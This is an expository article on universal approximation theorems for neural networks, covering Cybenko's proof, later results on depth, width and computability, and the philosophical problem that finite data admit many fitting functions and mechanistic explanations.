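# Universal approximation theorems and the non-uniqueness of explanations learned from finite data

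## What it means for data to have more than one explanation

Universal approximation theorems describe what neural networks can represent. In the usual form, given in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes, provided it has enough units and suitable settings. This flexibility is part of what makes networks useful, but it also makes a network's good fit to a set of examples weak evidence about the rule that produced them, because other functions the network can represent fit the same examples and give different answers elsewhere. The theorems alone do not establish this, because they compare a network with a target function over a whole region, whereas anyone learning from data has the target's values at only a finite number of points.

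### Learning from examples

Here, a learner is a rule that takes a finite list of examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, and returns a function. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good. The shopper rates each mango for color, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and for softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). The examples are mangoes the shopper has already bought and tried. The two ratings place each mango at a point in a square, so a function from mangoes to verdicts corresponds to the region of the square whose points it classifies as good.

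A practical learner considers only some of the possible regions. Its function class is the set of all functions it could return. One class might contain only the regions that a straight line cuts off. A neural network's class contains every function that the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit multiplies the components of the input x by weights of its own, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

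F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

A common choice for σ is the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number of hidden units, m, is the width of the network. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that people often use "weights" for all the adjustable numbers, including biases. Conventions for counting layers differ. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) treats the network above as having one layer, while many authors count the output as a layer too and call it a two-layer network. Training means adjusting the weights until F matches the examples well.

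Practitioners usually fit the function to one part of their examples, the training data, and test it on the rest, the held-out data. The standard theory assumes that both parts, and all later inputs, come independently from a single unknown probability distribution. The support of this data distribution is the part of the input space where examples can occur. If no stall ever sells a mango that is both dark green and mushy, that corner of the square lies outside the support, and neither the training data nor the held-out data will contain a point from it.

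A function fits exactly, or interpolates, when it matches every training example with zero error. How well it does on other inputs depends on how error is measured. Average error is the mean over inputs from a stated distribution; for the mangoes, it is the probability of misjudging one picked at random. Uniform error is the largest error at any input in the region, and it can be much larger than the average. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 values of a rapidly oscillating function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its error at the worst input was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large. Held-out data give a good estimate of average error but can easily miss a narrow stretch where the function is badly wrong.

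### The candidate set

Suppose three measurements give outputs 0, 1 and 2 at inputs 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The line f(x) = x passes through all three points. So does the curve g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added product is zero at 0, 1 and 2. The two functions differ between the points. At 0.5, the line gives 0.5 and the curve gives 0.875. The difference grows beyond the points, and at 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9.

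Both f and g are candidates, meaning functions in the learner's class that fit the given data, either exactly or within a stated tolerance. The candidate set contains all the candidates for a data set, so it depends on the class as well as the data. If the class contains only straight lines, f is the only candidate. Allowing quadratics adds no candidates, because only one polynomial of degree at most two passes through the three points, and here that polynomial is f. If cubics are also allowed, the candidates are the functions x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), one for each number c. If the class contains every continuous function, no finite list of such numbers is enough to describe the set.

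The size of a candidate set can be measured by its dimension, volume or width. There are infinitely many cubic candidates, but they form a one-dimensional family because a single number, c, identifies each of them. For a neural network, volume is the share of weight settings that produce a candidate. The width of the set (unrelated to the width of a network) is how far apart the candidates' answers are at a new input. At x = 3 the cubic candidates give 3 + 6c, which can be any number, so the data place no limit on the answer there.

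A learner still has to return one function. Sterkenburg and colleagues write that its designer must therefore choose which functions to consider and how to break ties among those that fit equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner select some candidates over others with the same fit. A bias toward the least curved function would select the line f. In deep learning, much of the tie-breaking happens during training, usually through stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

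### Rule, weights and mechanism

So far, an explanation has meant a function that gives the right output for each input. Someone who asks for the explanation of a network's behavior may instead want the weights that compute the function, or the mechanism, which is the sequence of intermediate steps from input to output. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar division for minds and brains, between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation of that algorithm. This division fits neural networks imperfectly, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that they blur the line between the algorithm and its implementation.

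An explanation can be unique at one of these levels and not at another. Reordering a network's hidden units, with each unit keeping its own weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. A learner could therefore have the one correct rule even though the weights that express it are not unique.

A network can have more than one mechanistic explanation even when a researcher knows all its weights and the rule it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The rule's truth table has only four rows, so there is no doubt about what the network computes. They then tested every circuit in the network, meaning every part that connects inputs to output, and found 85 that computed the rule perfectly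 on their own. For each of these circuits, there were on average 535.8 ways to interpret its units as logic gates.

Explanations of the same thing can differ without conflicting, because they may serve different purposes or work at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled out these differences by fixing both the network behavior to be explained and the standards an explanation must meet. Most of the explanations that met those standards still contradict one another, because they assign different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different units. In statistics, a model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one answer under stated assumptions. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues conclude that mechanistic explanation under current standards is not identifiable. They could search exhaustively only because the network was tiny, and the number of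 explanations they found does not carry over to large language models.

Explanations that differ at a lower level can also agree at a higher one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Earlier analyses gave conflicting accounts of how such networks work. Their circuits do differ, but the paper identifies a more abstract algorithm that the networks share. Anyone who claims that an explanation is or isn't unique therefore has to specify the level of abstraction.

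### Leibniz, Goodman, Duhem and Quine

The problem is older than neural networks. In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686; Jonathan Bennett's translation, 2017), Leibniz imagined someone scattering dots on a page at random, and held that a single formula could generate a line through all of them in the order they were drawn. He was making a theological point. Any world that God might have made would have followed some rule, so God's choice showed itself in an order with simple rules and rich results. But the same reasoning implies that more than one formula fits the dots. If another dot is added somewhere off the first line, a second line passes through the old dots and the new one. Leibniz also observed that whatever fits a very complex rule looks irregular, which suggests choosing the simplest rule that fits.

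In 1946 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle that makes "simplest" hard to define. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. The generalizations "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald examined after t. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires a date, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, so does defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", where a thing is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. The date therefore doesn't show that "grue" is the artificial word, and which generalization looks simpler depends on the language one starts from.

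Goodman's answer was entrenchment, which means preferring the word that people have used more often in past predictions. This is a fair description of how people choose, but it gives no assurance that the choice will turn out right.

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) restate the puzzle for a network that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. One rule outputs the animal shown, while another outputs the animal shown if that pixel is red and the opposite animal if it is yellow. The rules agree on all the training data but disagree on every photograph where the pixel is yellow, and a network can represent them about equally easily. Testing on held-out photographs from the same source does not help, because the pixel is red in those too, and photographs where it is yellow lie outside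 the support of the data distribution.

Aaronson and colleagues propose preferring rules that depend on few features of the input. Suppose the task is to predict whether a stone is green or blue, given its kind (emerald or sapphire) and the date. The "green" rule uses only the kind of stone, whereas the "grue" rule also uses the date. They prove that, with enough examples, every sparse rule that fits the training data will very probably be accurate on new data as well, so long as the new data match the old on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use. The other features may change in any way. The result is useful, but it requires first deciding what counts as a feature. If we define a feature that marks emeralds before the date and sapphires after it, "grue" depends on one feature and "green" depends on two. A second version of the theorem protects against a rotation of the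 input coordinates but not against a recoding like this one, so Goodman's difficulty remains.

Goodman's puzzle concerns one generalization at a time. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, argued more broadly that evidence underdetermines scientific theory. Kyle Stanford, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, finds two claims in their work. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails. A hypothesis yields predictions only with the help of background assumptions, so the failure does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false. Foucault, for example, found that light travels faster in air than in water, which contradicted the particle theory. Duhem held that this result condemned Newton's whole system of optics without showing which part was wrong. Contrastive underdetermination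 arises when predictions succeed, because the evidence that supports one theory may support others just as well. The candidate set is a case of contrastive underdetermination.

Stanford illustrates this with curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many. In the example above, a fourth measurement of 3 at x = 3 rules out every cubic candidate except the line, but x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) then fits for any c. Stanford cautions that this does not directly show anything about science, because scientists rarely choose theories by drawing curves through points. A learner of the kind described here does fit curves to points, so the problem applies directly to machine learning.

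More evidence breaks some ties between explanations, but Quine believed that others never break. Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, quotes his claim that physical theory is "underdetermined even by all possible observations", and his later clarification that he meant our total system of the world, not every theory within it. Both kinds of tie occur in learning from data. If two continuous candidates differ somewhere inside the support, enough further examples will separate them. But the two pixel rules stay tied however many photographs arrive from the old source. Two mechanisms that compute the same function also stay tied if only their inputs and outputs are observed.

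Candidates that fit the data equally well are not necessarily equally believable. Einstein said in 1918 that any number of systems of physics might in theory be equally well justified, but that in practice one had always proved superior. Bergström doubts that anyone could show this against every conceivable rival, rather than just the rivals people have proposed. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that defenders of underdetermination treat every logically possible response to the evidence as reasonable, when ordinary principles of good reasoning exclude many of them. On Quine's view, those principles are themselves beliefs, open to revision like any other. A learner's inductive bias plays the same role as such principles, but we can run the learner to see which candidate it returns. Whether that candidate is the right one depends on how well the bias suits the problem, which we cannot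 determine from an exact fit to the training data.

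## What the universal approximation theorems prove

The universal approximation theorems prove, for certain kinds of neural network, that any continuous function on a closed, bounded region can be approximated as closely as desired by some network of that kind, if its size is not limited. Cybenko (1989) proved the best-known version in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, for networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs. With a single input, a much simpler proof works, and it also shows how to construct the network.

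### A staircase with one input

Let f be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds C in either direction, so that its values at any two inputs x and y differ by at most C|x − y|. As the activation function, take the step function H, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. To approximate f with an error of at most ε, divide the interval into m equal pieces, where m is C/ε rounded up. Call the left ends of the pieces t₀ = 0, t₁ = 1/m, t₂ = 2/m and so on, and build this network:

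F(x) = f(t₀)H(x − t₀) + [f(t₁) − f(t₀)]H(x − t₁) + … + [f(tₘ₋₁) − f(tₘ₋₂)]H(x − tₘ₋₁)

Each hidden unit switches on when x reaches its breakpoint and adds the change in f since the previous breakpoint. The sum at x is therefore the value of f at the last breakpoint x has reached. That breakpoint is at most 1/m away, and f can change by at most C/m over this distance, which is no more than ε. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* presents this as one of the easiest universal approximation theorems to prove, though a somewhat inefficient one.

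For example, the slope of f(x) = x² between 0 and 1 is at most 2. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the construction uses 200 units, with breakpoints 0.005 apart. The unit at 0.5 has output weight 0.5² − 0.495² = 0.004975. At x = 0.503 the network's output is 0.25 and the target is 0.253009, an error of about 0.003. The largest error is at x = 1, where the output is 0.995² = 0.990025 and the error is 0.009975, just under ε. 100 units are enough if each step's height is the value of f at the middle of its piece instead of the left end, because x is then at most half a piece from the point that sets the height.

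Sigmoids can replace the steps because, when λ is large, σ(λ(x − t)) rises from 0 to 1 almost at once as x passes t. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this is why arguments about steps often have smooth counterparts. Each sigmoid takes intermediate values near its breakpoint, but this adds little error because no step is higher than ε.

Several inputs make the problem harder. A grid with 200 pieces along each side has 200ᵈ cells for d inputs, or about 10²³ cells for ten inputs. Filling a single cell is also difficult. A hidden unit's output depends only on the number w·x + b, so it is constant in every direction perpendicular to w. It forms a step with an endless straight edge, but filling one cell requires a box. Hutter points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that, with two or more inputs, no network with one hidden layer can be zero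 outside a bounded region unless it is zero everywhere. A second hidden layer can combine steps into boxes, but it is not obvious that one hidden layer is enough.

### Cybenko's theorem

A function is sigmoidal if it approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. Let σ be any continuous sigmoidal function and n any number of inputs. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]ⁿ and every tolerance ε > 0, some network F with one hidden layer of finite width and activation function σ satisfies |F(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the cube.

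The activation function is fixed first and is the same for every unit and every target. It need not be increasing. The target can be any continuous function, however steep or jagged, and the tolerance ε can be any positive number. The width and weights are chosen after the target and the tolerance, so they may depend on both, and a smaller tolerance may require a larger network. A single network must stay within ε of the target at every point of the cube, so the theorem controls the uniform error, not just the average error.

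The tolerance cannot be zero, because a network built from logistic sigmoids has a smooth graph and can't exactly equal a function with a corner, such as |x − ½|, however wide the network is. *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that the theorem extends from the cube to any closed, bounded region, and to functions with several outputs by treating each output separately.

Classification needs a separate result because a function that jumps from "bad mango" to "good mango" is not continuous. Cybenko showed that a network can come within ε of the right label for such functions everywhere except on a set whose volume is at most ε, but this result does not specify where that set lies. He also showed that, for a single closed region, a network can correctly classify every point inside the region and every point at least ε away from it, so any errors lie in a thin layer just outside.

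### How the proof works

Cybenko argued by contradiction. Let S be the set of all functions that networks with one hidden layer and activation σ can compute, at every width. Sums and multiples of functions in S are also in S, so S is a linear space, like a plane through the origin but with infinitely many dimensions. Suppose that some continuous function is still missing after we add to S every function that its members approach arbitrarily closely.

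In ordinary space, every plane through the origin has a perpendicular direction. Vectors in the plane have no component in that direction, and all other vectors do. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives something similar for functions. If the networks cannot approximate every continuous function on the cube, there is a linear rule L that assigns a number to every continuous function, gives 0 for those the networks can approximate, and does not give 0 for all of them. By the Riesz representation theorem, L is integration against a signed measure μ, which spreads positive and negative weight over the cube. Since L is not always zero, μ is not zero either. A single neuron is itself a small network, so the integral of every neuron against μ is zero, whatever the neuron's weights.

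The activation function σ(t) = t is not universal, and it gives a simple example of such a measure. With this activation, every network with one input computes a straight line. The measure has weight 1 at x = 0, weight −2 at x = ½ and weight 1 at x = 1. The integral of a function h against it is h(0) − 2h(½) + h(1), which is zero for every straight line but 0 − ½ + 1 = ½ for x². The sizes of the three weights add up to 4, so every straight line differs from x² by at least ½ ÷ 4 = ⅛ somewhere between 0 and 1, and none of these networks can approximate x² more closely than that.

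No such measure exists for a sigmoidal activation. Multiplying w·x + b by a growing number and then adding a fixed constant c makes a neuron steeper. In the limit, the neuron equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary, 0 on the other side and σ(c) on the boundary itself. Its integral is zero at every step, so the total weight on the first side plus σ(c) times the weight on the boundary must also be zero. This holds for every c, and σ(c) takes more than one value, so both weights are zero. Each side of any flat cut through the cube therefore has a total weight of zero. The three-point measure above does not meet this condition, because a cut at x = ¾ leaves a weight of 1 on the right.

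If all the weight were positive, the proof would end here, but μ is a signed measure, so positive and negative weights might still cancel on each side of every cut. To rule this out, the proof makes many parallel cuts perpendicular to a chosen direction. The slab between two neighboring cuts also has a total weight of zero, since it is the difference between two sides. A continuous function that varies only in the chosen direction is almost constant on each thin slab, so its integral against μ is zero. The waves sin(w·x) and cos(w·x) are such functions for every direction and wavelength. Their integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, and a measure whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere is itself zero. This contradicts the earlier step, which gave a nonzero μ, so no continuous function is missing.

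### What later theorems changed

Two other papers reached the same conclusion in 1989 with different proofs. Funahashi used Fourier analysis and assumed an increasing sigmoidal activation. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White also assumed an increasing activation. They first let networks multiply the outputs of their units, then used cosines to remove the products, since the product of two cosines is a sum of cosines.

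In 1991 Hornik showed that the activation function need not be S-shaped. Any continuous, bounded, non-constant function works, including a bell-shaped curve. In 1993 Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation function are universal if and only if that function is not a polynomial. Their result covers unbounded functions such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is 0 for negative t and t otherwise, and is now the most popular choice. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a later survey by Pinkus traces this result to Laurent Schwartz in 1944.

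It is easy to see why polynomials fail. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every network is a polynomial of degree at most k, and extra width cannot raise the degree. For the other direction, Hutter sketches a proof in which smooth neurons imitate polynomials. For a small number h, the combination

[σ(hx + b) − 2σ(b) + σ(−hx + b)] / h²

is close to σ″(b)x², where σ″ is the second derivative. Dividing by σ″(b) gives an approximation to x² from three neurons. Higher powers need more neurons, and a suitable b exists for every power as long as σ is not a polynomial. The price is large weights. With the logistic sigmoid, b = 1 and h = 0.01, the output weights are about 110,000 and 220,000 in size, and they nearly cancel. Cybenko likewise required that nothing constrain the number of units or the size of the weights.

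None of these results gives the number of units a target needs. In 1993 Barron bounded that number for targets made up of waves that are not too strong at high frequencies. He defined a number B by multiplying the strength of each wave by its frequency and adding up the results. If the inputs lie within a distance r of the origin, about m units are enough to bring the average squared error down to 4r²B²/m. With r = B = 1, 40,000 units give an average squared error of at most 0.0001, or a typical error of 0.01. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, although B can grow with it. The error shrinks at this rate because such a target is an average of infinitely many neurons, and averaging a random sample of m of them gives an estimate whose squared error is proportional to 1/m. The formula does not bound the uniform error. *Mathematics of Data Science* reports that without an assumption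 like Barron's, the size needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs for the usual classes of smooth functions, and no construction avoids this.

Deep, narrow networks can also be universal. Hanin and Sellke showed in 2017 that ReLU networks with d inputs and one output are universal when every hidden layer has width d + 1 and the number of layers is unlimited, and that no smaller width is enough. Depth also lets networks compute some functions with far fewer units. On the interval from 0 to 1, two ReLU units can compute the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output back in as the next input doubles the number of peaks each time, so ten layers of two units produce 512 peaks. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to compute the same function, because its graph has 1,024 straight pieces and each ReLU unit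 adds only one bend. Telgarsky built on this idea in 2016 to prove that shallow networks need exponentially many units to approximate some functions that small deep networks can compute. Depth therefore doesn't change which functions networks can approximate when their size is unlimited, but it does change which ones a network of moderate size can approximate.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, turn one sequence of vectors into another. In 2020 Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved that transformers given each item's position can approximate any continuous function between sequences of a fixed length on a closed, bounded region. Their theorem bounds the average error.

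All these theorems assume that networks calculate with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A network with p weights of 32 bits each has at most 2³²ᵖ possible settings, so any fixed architecture can compute only finitely many functions. But a computer also has only finitely many possible inputs, so a network can possibly match a function's rounded values exactly on all of them. In 2025 Geonho Hwang and colleagues proved that networks using floating-point arithmetic, the standard rounded arithmetic of computers, can do this for any target function.

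### Polynomials are universal too

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval as closely as one likes. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem generalizes this to other families of continuous functions on a closed, bounded region. A family is universal if it contains the constant functions, it contains all sums, multiples and products of its members, and, for any two different points in the region, it has a member with different values at those points. Polynomials in any number of variables meet these conditions, and so do finite sums of sines and cosines.

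In the worst case, adding adjustable numbers reduces the error no faster for networks than for polynomials. For functions of n inputs with s derivatives of limited size, Hutter reports that any approximation method whose p adjustable numbers vary continuously with the target has a worst-case error of at least a constant times p to the power −s/n. Polynomials achieve this rate, and so do networks with one hidden layer and ordinary smooth activations. With ten inputs and one derivative, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten billion times as many numbers. If networks learn well where polynomials do not, universality cannot explain the difference, because both families are universal. The explanation must lie in the particular functions people want to learn or in how training selects among the available functions.

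### No width fixed in advance

For ordinary activation functions, no fixed width is enough to approximate every target function well. The output of a network with one input and one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units has at most 201 straight pieces. The wave sin(400πx) has 200 peaks and 200 troughs between 0 and 1. Any continuous function that stays less than 1 away from it must change sign between each neighboring peak and trough, which is 399 times. Each straight piece can cross zero only once, so the network's output can change sign at most 201 times. Its largest error is therefore at least 1, which is no better than always outputting zero.

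There are exceptions, but they are artificial. Hutter describes an activation function that places all polynomials with rational coefficients side by side along the number line, with smooth joins between them. A single neuron can then approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, because its bias selects which polynomial it uses. With an activation function like this, a network with two hidden layers of fixed size can approximate every continuous function of n inputs. But a slight change in the target may require a large change in the bias, and gradient descent, with its small steps, would have to pass through many bad approximations on the way.

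Fixing the architecture can also rule out robustness to small input changes, even when it allows a good fit. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, studied certain classification problems with ReLU networks. For any fixed architecture, given enough examples, some network of that architecture very probably classifies all the training and validation data correctly. But for every network of that architecture, a single tiny shift in at most two input coordinates makes it misclassify many of the examples. A different network classifies every example and nearby inputs correctly, but its dimensions depend on the data.

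### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

Cybenko's proof shows that suitable weights exist but gives no way to find them. Other proofs, such as the staircase argument, construct a network, but they start from a complete description of the target function, not from examples. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, constructed problems in scientific computing for which accurate networks provably exist but no training algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute them. The preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, shows that for any whole number K above 2, there are problems where no algorithm can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half. For these problems, an algorithm can reach K −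 1 digits, but there is no limit on the number of training examples it may need. A limited number is enough for K − 2 digits.

A small example shows how a tie between two answers can lead to this kind of result. Suppose an algorithm must find weights with w₁ + a·w₂ = 1 that make |w₁| + |w₂| as small as possible. It can read a to any accuracy, but never exactly. If a is slightly above 1, the best weights are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/a. If a is slightly below 1, they are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. If every reading is 1, the algorithm must still stop at some point and give an answer, while a could still be slightly above or below 1. Any answer it gives is far from the best weights in at least one of the two cases. An algorithm that picks between the two solutions with a fair coin toss is right half the time.

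Bastounis and colleagues found the same limit of one half for networks that come close to minimizing standard measures of training error. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can find the exact loss-minimizing weights for a certain shallow network, but leaves open whether an algorithm could approximate the function those weights compute. All three results rest on problems that mathematicians built to be difficult, and they are compatible with training usually working in practice. They do show that the existence of a good network does not guarantee a method for computing one.

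### Finite samples, other inputs and uniqueness

The theorems do not involve data. Zhao divides the excess error of a trained network into the gap between that network and the best one in its class, and the gap between the best one in the class and the ideal predictor. Universal approximation makes the second gap small but has no bearing on the first. The staircase's weights depend on only 200 values of the target, but its guarantee also depends on the limit on the target's slope. The function x² + 0.3 sin(200πx) has the same values as x² at all 200 breakpoints, so it yields the same staircase, which is wrong by up to about 0.3 between breakpoints. This function's slope reaches about 190, so the construction would need roughly 19,000 units to approximate it within 0.01.

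The theorems don't cover inputs outside the region, where the output depends on which network one has chosen. The staircase for x² stays at 0.990025 for every input above 0.995, so at x = 2 it is wrong by about 3. With a larger region, the same problem would occur farther out. Every sigmoidal network has bounded output while x² grows without limit, so no such network stays within a fixed distance of x² on the whole number line.

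The theorems guarantee that at least one approximating network exists, and it follows that there are infinitely many. Suppose a network stays within ε/2 of the target. Sufficiently small changes to its weights produce infinitely many networks within ε/2 of it, and all of these stay within ε of the target. The staircases with 100 and 200 units both approximate x² within 0.01, although they have different numbers of weights.

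Inside the region, however, this freedom is limited. If two networks are both within ε of the same target at every point, they are also within 2ε of each other there. As ε shrinks, the functions they compute must converge, even if their weights are completely different.

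## Why a flexible learner can always fit the same data in another way

For any input outside the training data, a universal class contains networks that fit the data equally well but disagree at that input by an arbitrarily large amount. This is possible because fitting the data requires a network to be close to the target only at the training inputs. If two networks were close to the same target over a whole region, they would have to nearly agree throughout it.

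### The existence argument

Take a data set of n examples in which no input appears twice. Choose any new input x* and any number v. Some continuous function passes through all n examples and equals v at x*. With one input, joining the n + 1 points by straight segments produces such a function. With several inputs, a sum of cones does the same job. Let r be the smallest distance between any two of the n + 1 inputs. For each input p with required output y, the cone

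y · max(0, 1 − |x − p|/r)

equals y at p and falls to zero at distance r, so it is zero at all the other inputs. The sum of the cones therefore has the required value at every one of them.

All n + 1 inputs lie in some closed, bounded box, so a universal class contains a function within ε of this sum throughout the box. That function is within ε of every training output and within ε of v at x*, and v can be any number. With ε = 0.001, a network built for v = 0 and another built for v = 100 both match every training output to within 0.001, but their answers at x* differ by at least 99.998. The two networks are rivals, meaning that they fit the same data but give different answers somewhere. Adding more cones to the sum would set the answers at any finite number of new inputs at once.

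For classification, a network that fits the labels closely enough also classifies every data point correctly. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the predicted class is the sign of the network's output, any output within ½ of the correct label gives the correct class. For numerical outputs, a fit within ε may still not be exact.

### From a close fit to an exact one

Networks with one hidden layer can match the n training outputs exactly while giving any chosen value v at one further input. The sum of two such networks is another such network, as is any multiple of one. The lists of outputs they can produce at the n + 1 inputs therefore form a flat space through the origin, such as a line or a plane, inside the space of all lists of n + 1 numbers. A list outside this flat space would be some positive distance from it, and no network could come closer than that. By the universal approximation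 theorem, however, networks can come as close as we like to any list, so the flat space must contain every list.

A network family without universality may be unable to fit the data. For example, with the activation σ(t) = t, networks with one input compute only straight lines, and no line gives the outputs 0, 0 and 1 at inputs 0, ½ and 1.

This argument does not give the number of units needed. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, proved that n hidden units can fit any n distinct points exactly, for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Earlier proofs had covered only certain bounded activations. Pinkus first projects the inputs onto a direction that keeps them distinct, which reduces the problem to one input variable. Hutter notes that a random direction almost surely works. The n output weights must then satisfy n linear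 equations, and Pinkus shows that some choice of steepness and bias for each unit makes these equations solvable for any outputs. Otherwise, some nonzero measure on the n points would integrate every neuron to zero, which universality rules out, as in Cybenko's proof. Applying the theorem to the n examples and the point (x*, v) gives an exact rival with n + 1 hidden units.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows how to build a ReLU network that fits n points with d inputs each. The network needs only 2n + d weights, because all n hidden units share the same d input weights. These shared weights turn each point into a single number. In increasing order, the numbers are t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and the units' breakpoints alternate with them, so that b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ and so on. At t₁ only the first unit is on, so the first training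 output determines its output weight. At t₂ the first two units are on, and since the first output weight is already known, the second training output determines the second. The remaining output weights are found in the same way.

Consider again the three measurements 0, 1 and 2 at inputs 0, 1 and 2. With breakpoints at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the output weights come out as 0, 2 and −2, which gives the network

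F(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5)

The network fits all three points exactly, but it is not the line f(x) = x. It gives 0 at 0.5, and 2 at every input from 1.5 upward. Moving the middle breakpoint from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the last two weights to 10 and −18, and the network then still fits the three points but gives 6 at 1.5.

The same construction works for large data sets. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, after cropping each image to 2,352 numbers. If no two images are identical, 102,352 weights are enough to give every training image any desired output. With 122,352 weights, a network can classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. One of the networks they trained had 1,649,402 weights. Its architecture was different, so its larger size does not prove that it could also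 do this, but their random-label experiment shows that it could fit arbitrary labels on the training images.

### A bump between the data points

A rival can also agree with the original function almost everywhere. Define

B(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2)

Up to x = 1 all three units are off and B is zero. Between 1 and 1.5 only the first unit is on, and B rises with slope 1 to a height of 0.5. The second unit then changes the slope to −1, which brings B back to zero at x = 2, and the third unit keeps it there. Since B is zero at 0, 1 and 2, the function x + c·B(x) fits all three measurements for every number c. At x = 1.5 the function is 1.5 + 0.5c. It equals v when c = 2v − 3, so v = 100 requires c = 197 and v = −10 requires c = −23. The whole function uses five hidden units, three for B and two for the line, which is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

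Now suppose a fourth measurement gives 1.5 at x = 1.5. This forces c to be zero and removes every rival in the family. If the measurement had been 7, it would have removed the line instead and left only the function with c = 11. Data do narrow the choice among functions already under consideration. But a narrower bump fits into the gap between 1.5 and 2:

B₂(x) = ReLU(x − 1.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.75) + ReLU(x − 2)

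This bump is zero at all four inputs and has a height of 0.25 at 1.75, so x + c·B₂(x) fits the four measurements and equals 1.75 + 0.25c at 1.75. To reach 100 there, c must be 393, about twice its previous value. Each halving of the gap roughly doubles the slope and the output weights that a rival needs to reach a given height. The existence argument works for any finite number of measurements because it limits neither, but it would fail if steepness were limited.

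### What universality adds

Even a class of functions that is not universal can fit the same data in more than one way if it has more freedom than the data constrain. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its intercept. Infinitely many lines pass through a single example, and at any other input they can take any value. Two examples with different inputs determine exactly one line, and a third either lies on that line or leaves no line that fits all three. A linear function of more input variables has more adjustable numbers, so it takes more examples to determine it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a linear model can fit any labels when it has at least as many input variables as examples and the examples are linearly independent. If it has more input variables than examples, it can do so in infinitely many ways.

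A universal class contains rival functions for every finite data set, so no number of examples is enough to single one out. Each new example produces another finite data set, to which the existence argument applies again. A class of fixed size may contain rivals for some data sets but not for others. For example, networks with five ReLU units always include rivals to the line f(x) = x, however many points on it are measured, because three of the units can form a bump between any two neighboring inputs. But five units allow at most five bends, so these networks cannot fit data that change direction more than five times.

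Universal approximation also guarantees that functions fitting the same data can take any value at inputs outside the data. There may be infinitely many ways for a network with a logistic sigmoid on its output to fit the data, but all of them give outputs between 0 and 1.

Universality is sufficient for unlimited rivals but not necessary, because some classes have both properties without being universal. Pinkus remarks that being able to fit points exactly does not, in general, imply being able to approximate well. For example, the continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose average is zero can have any values at any finite set of points, because a bump between the points can bring the average back to zero. Yet each of these functions must be zero or negative somewhere, so each differs from the constant function 1 by at least 1 at some input.

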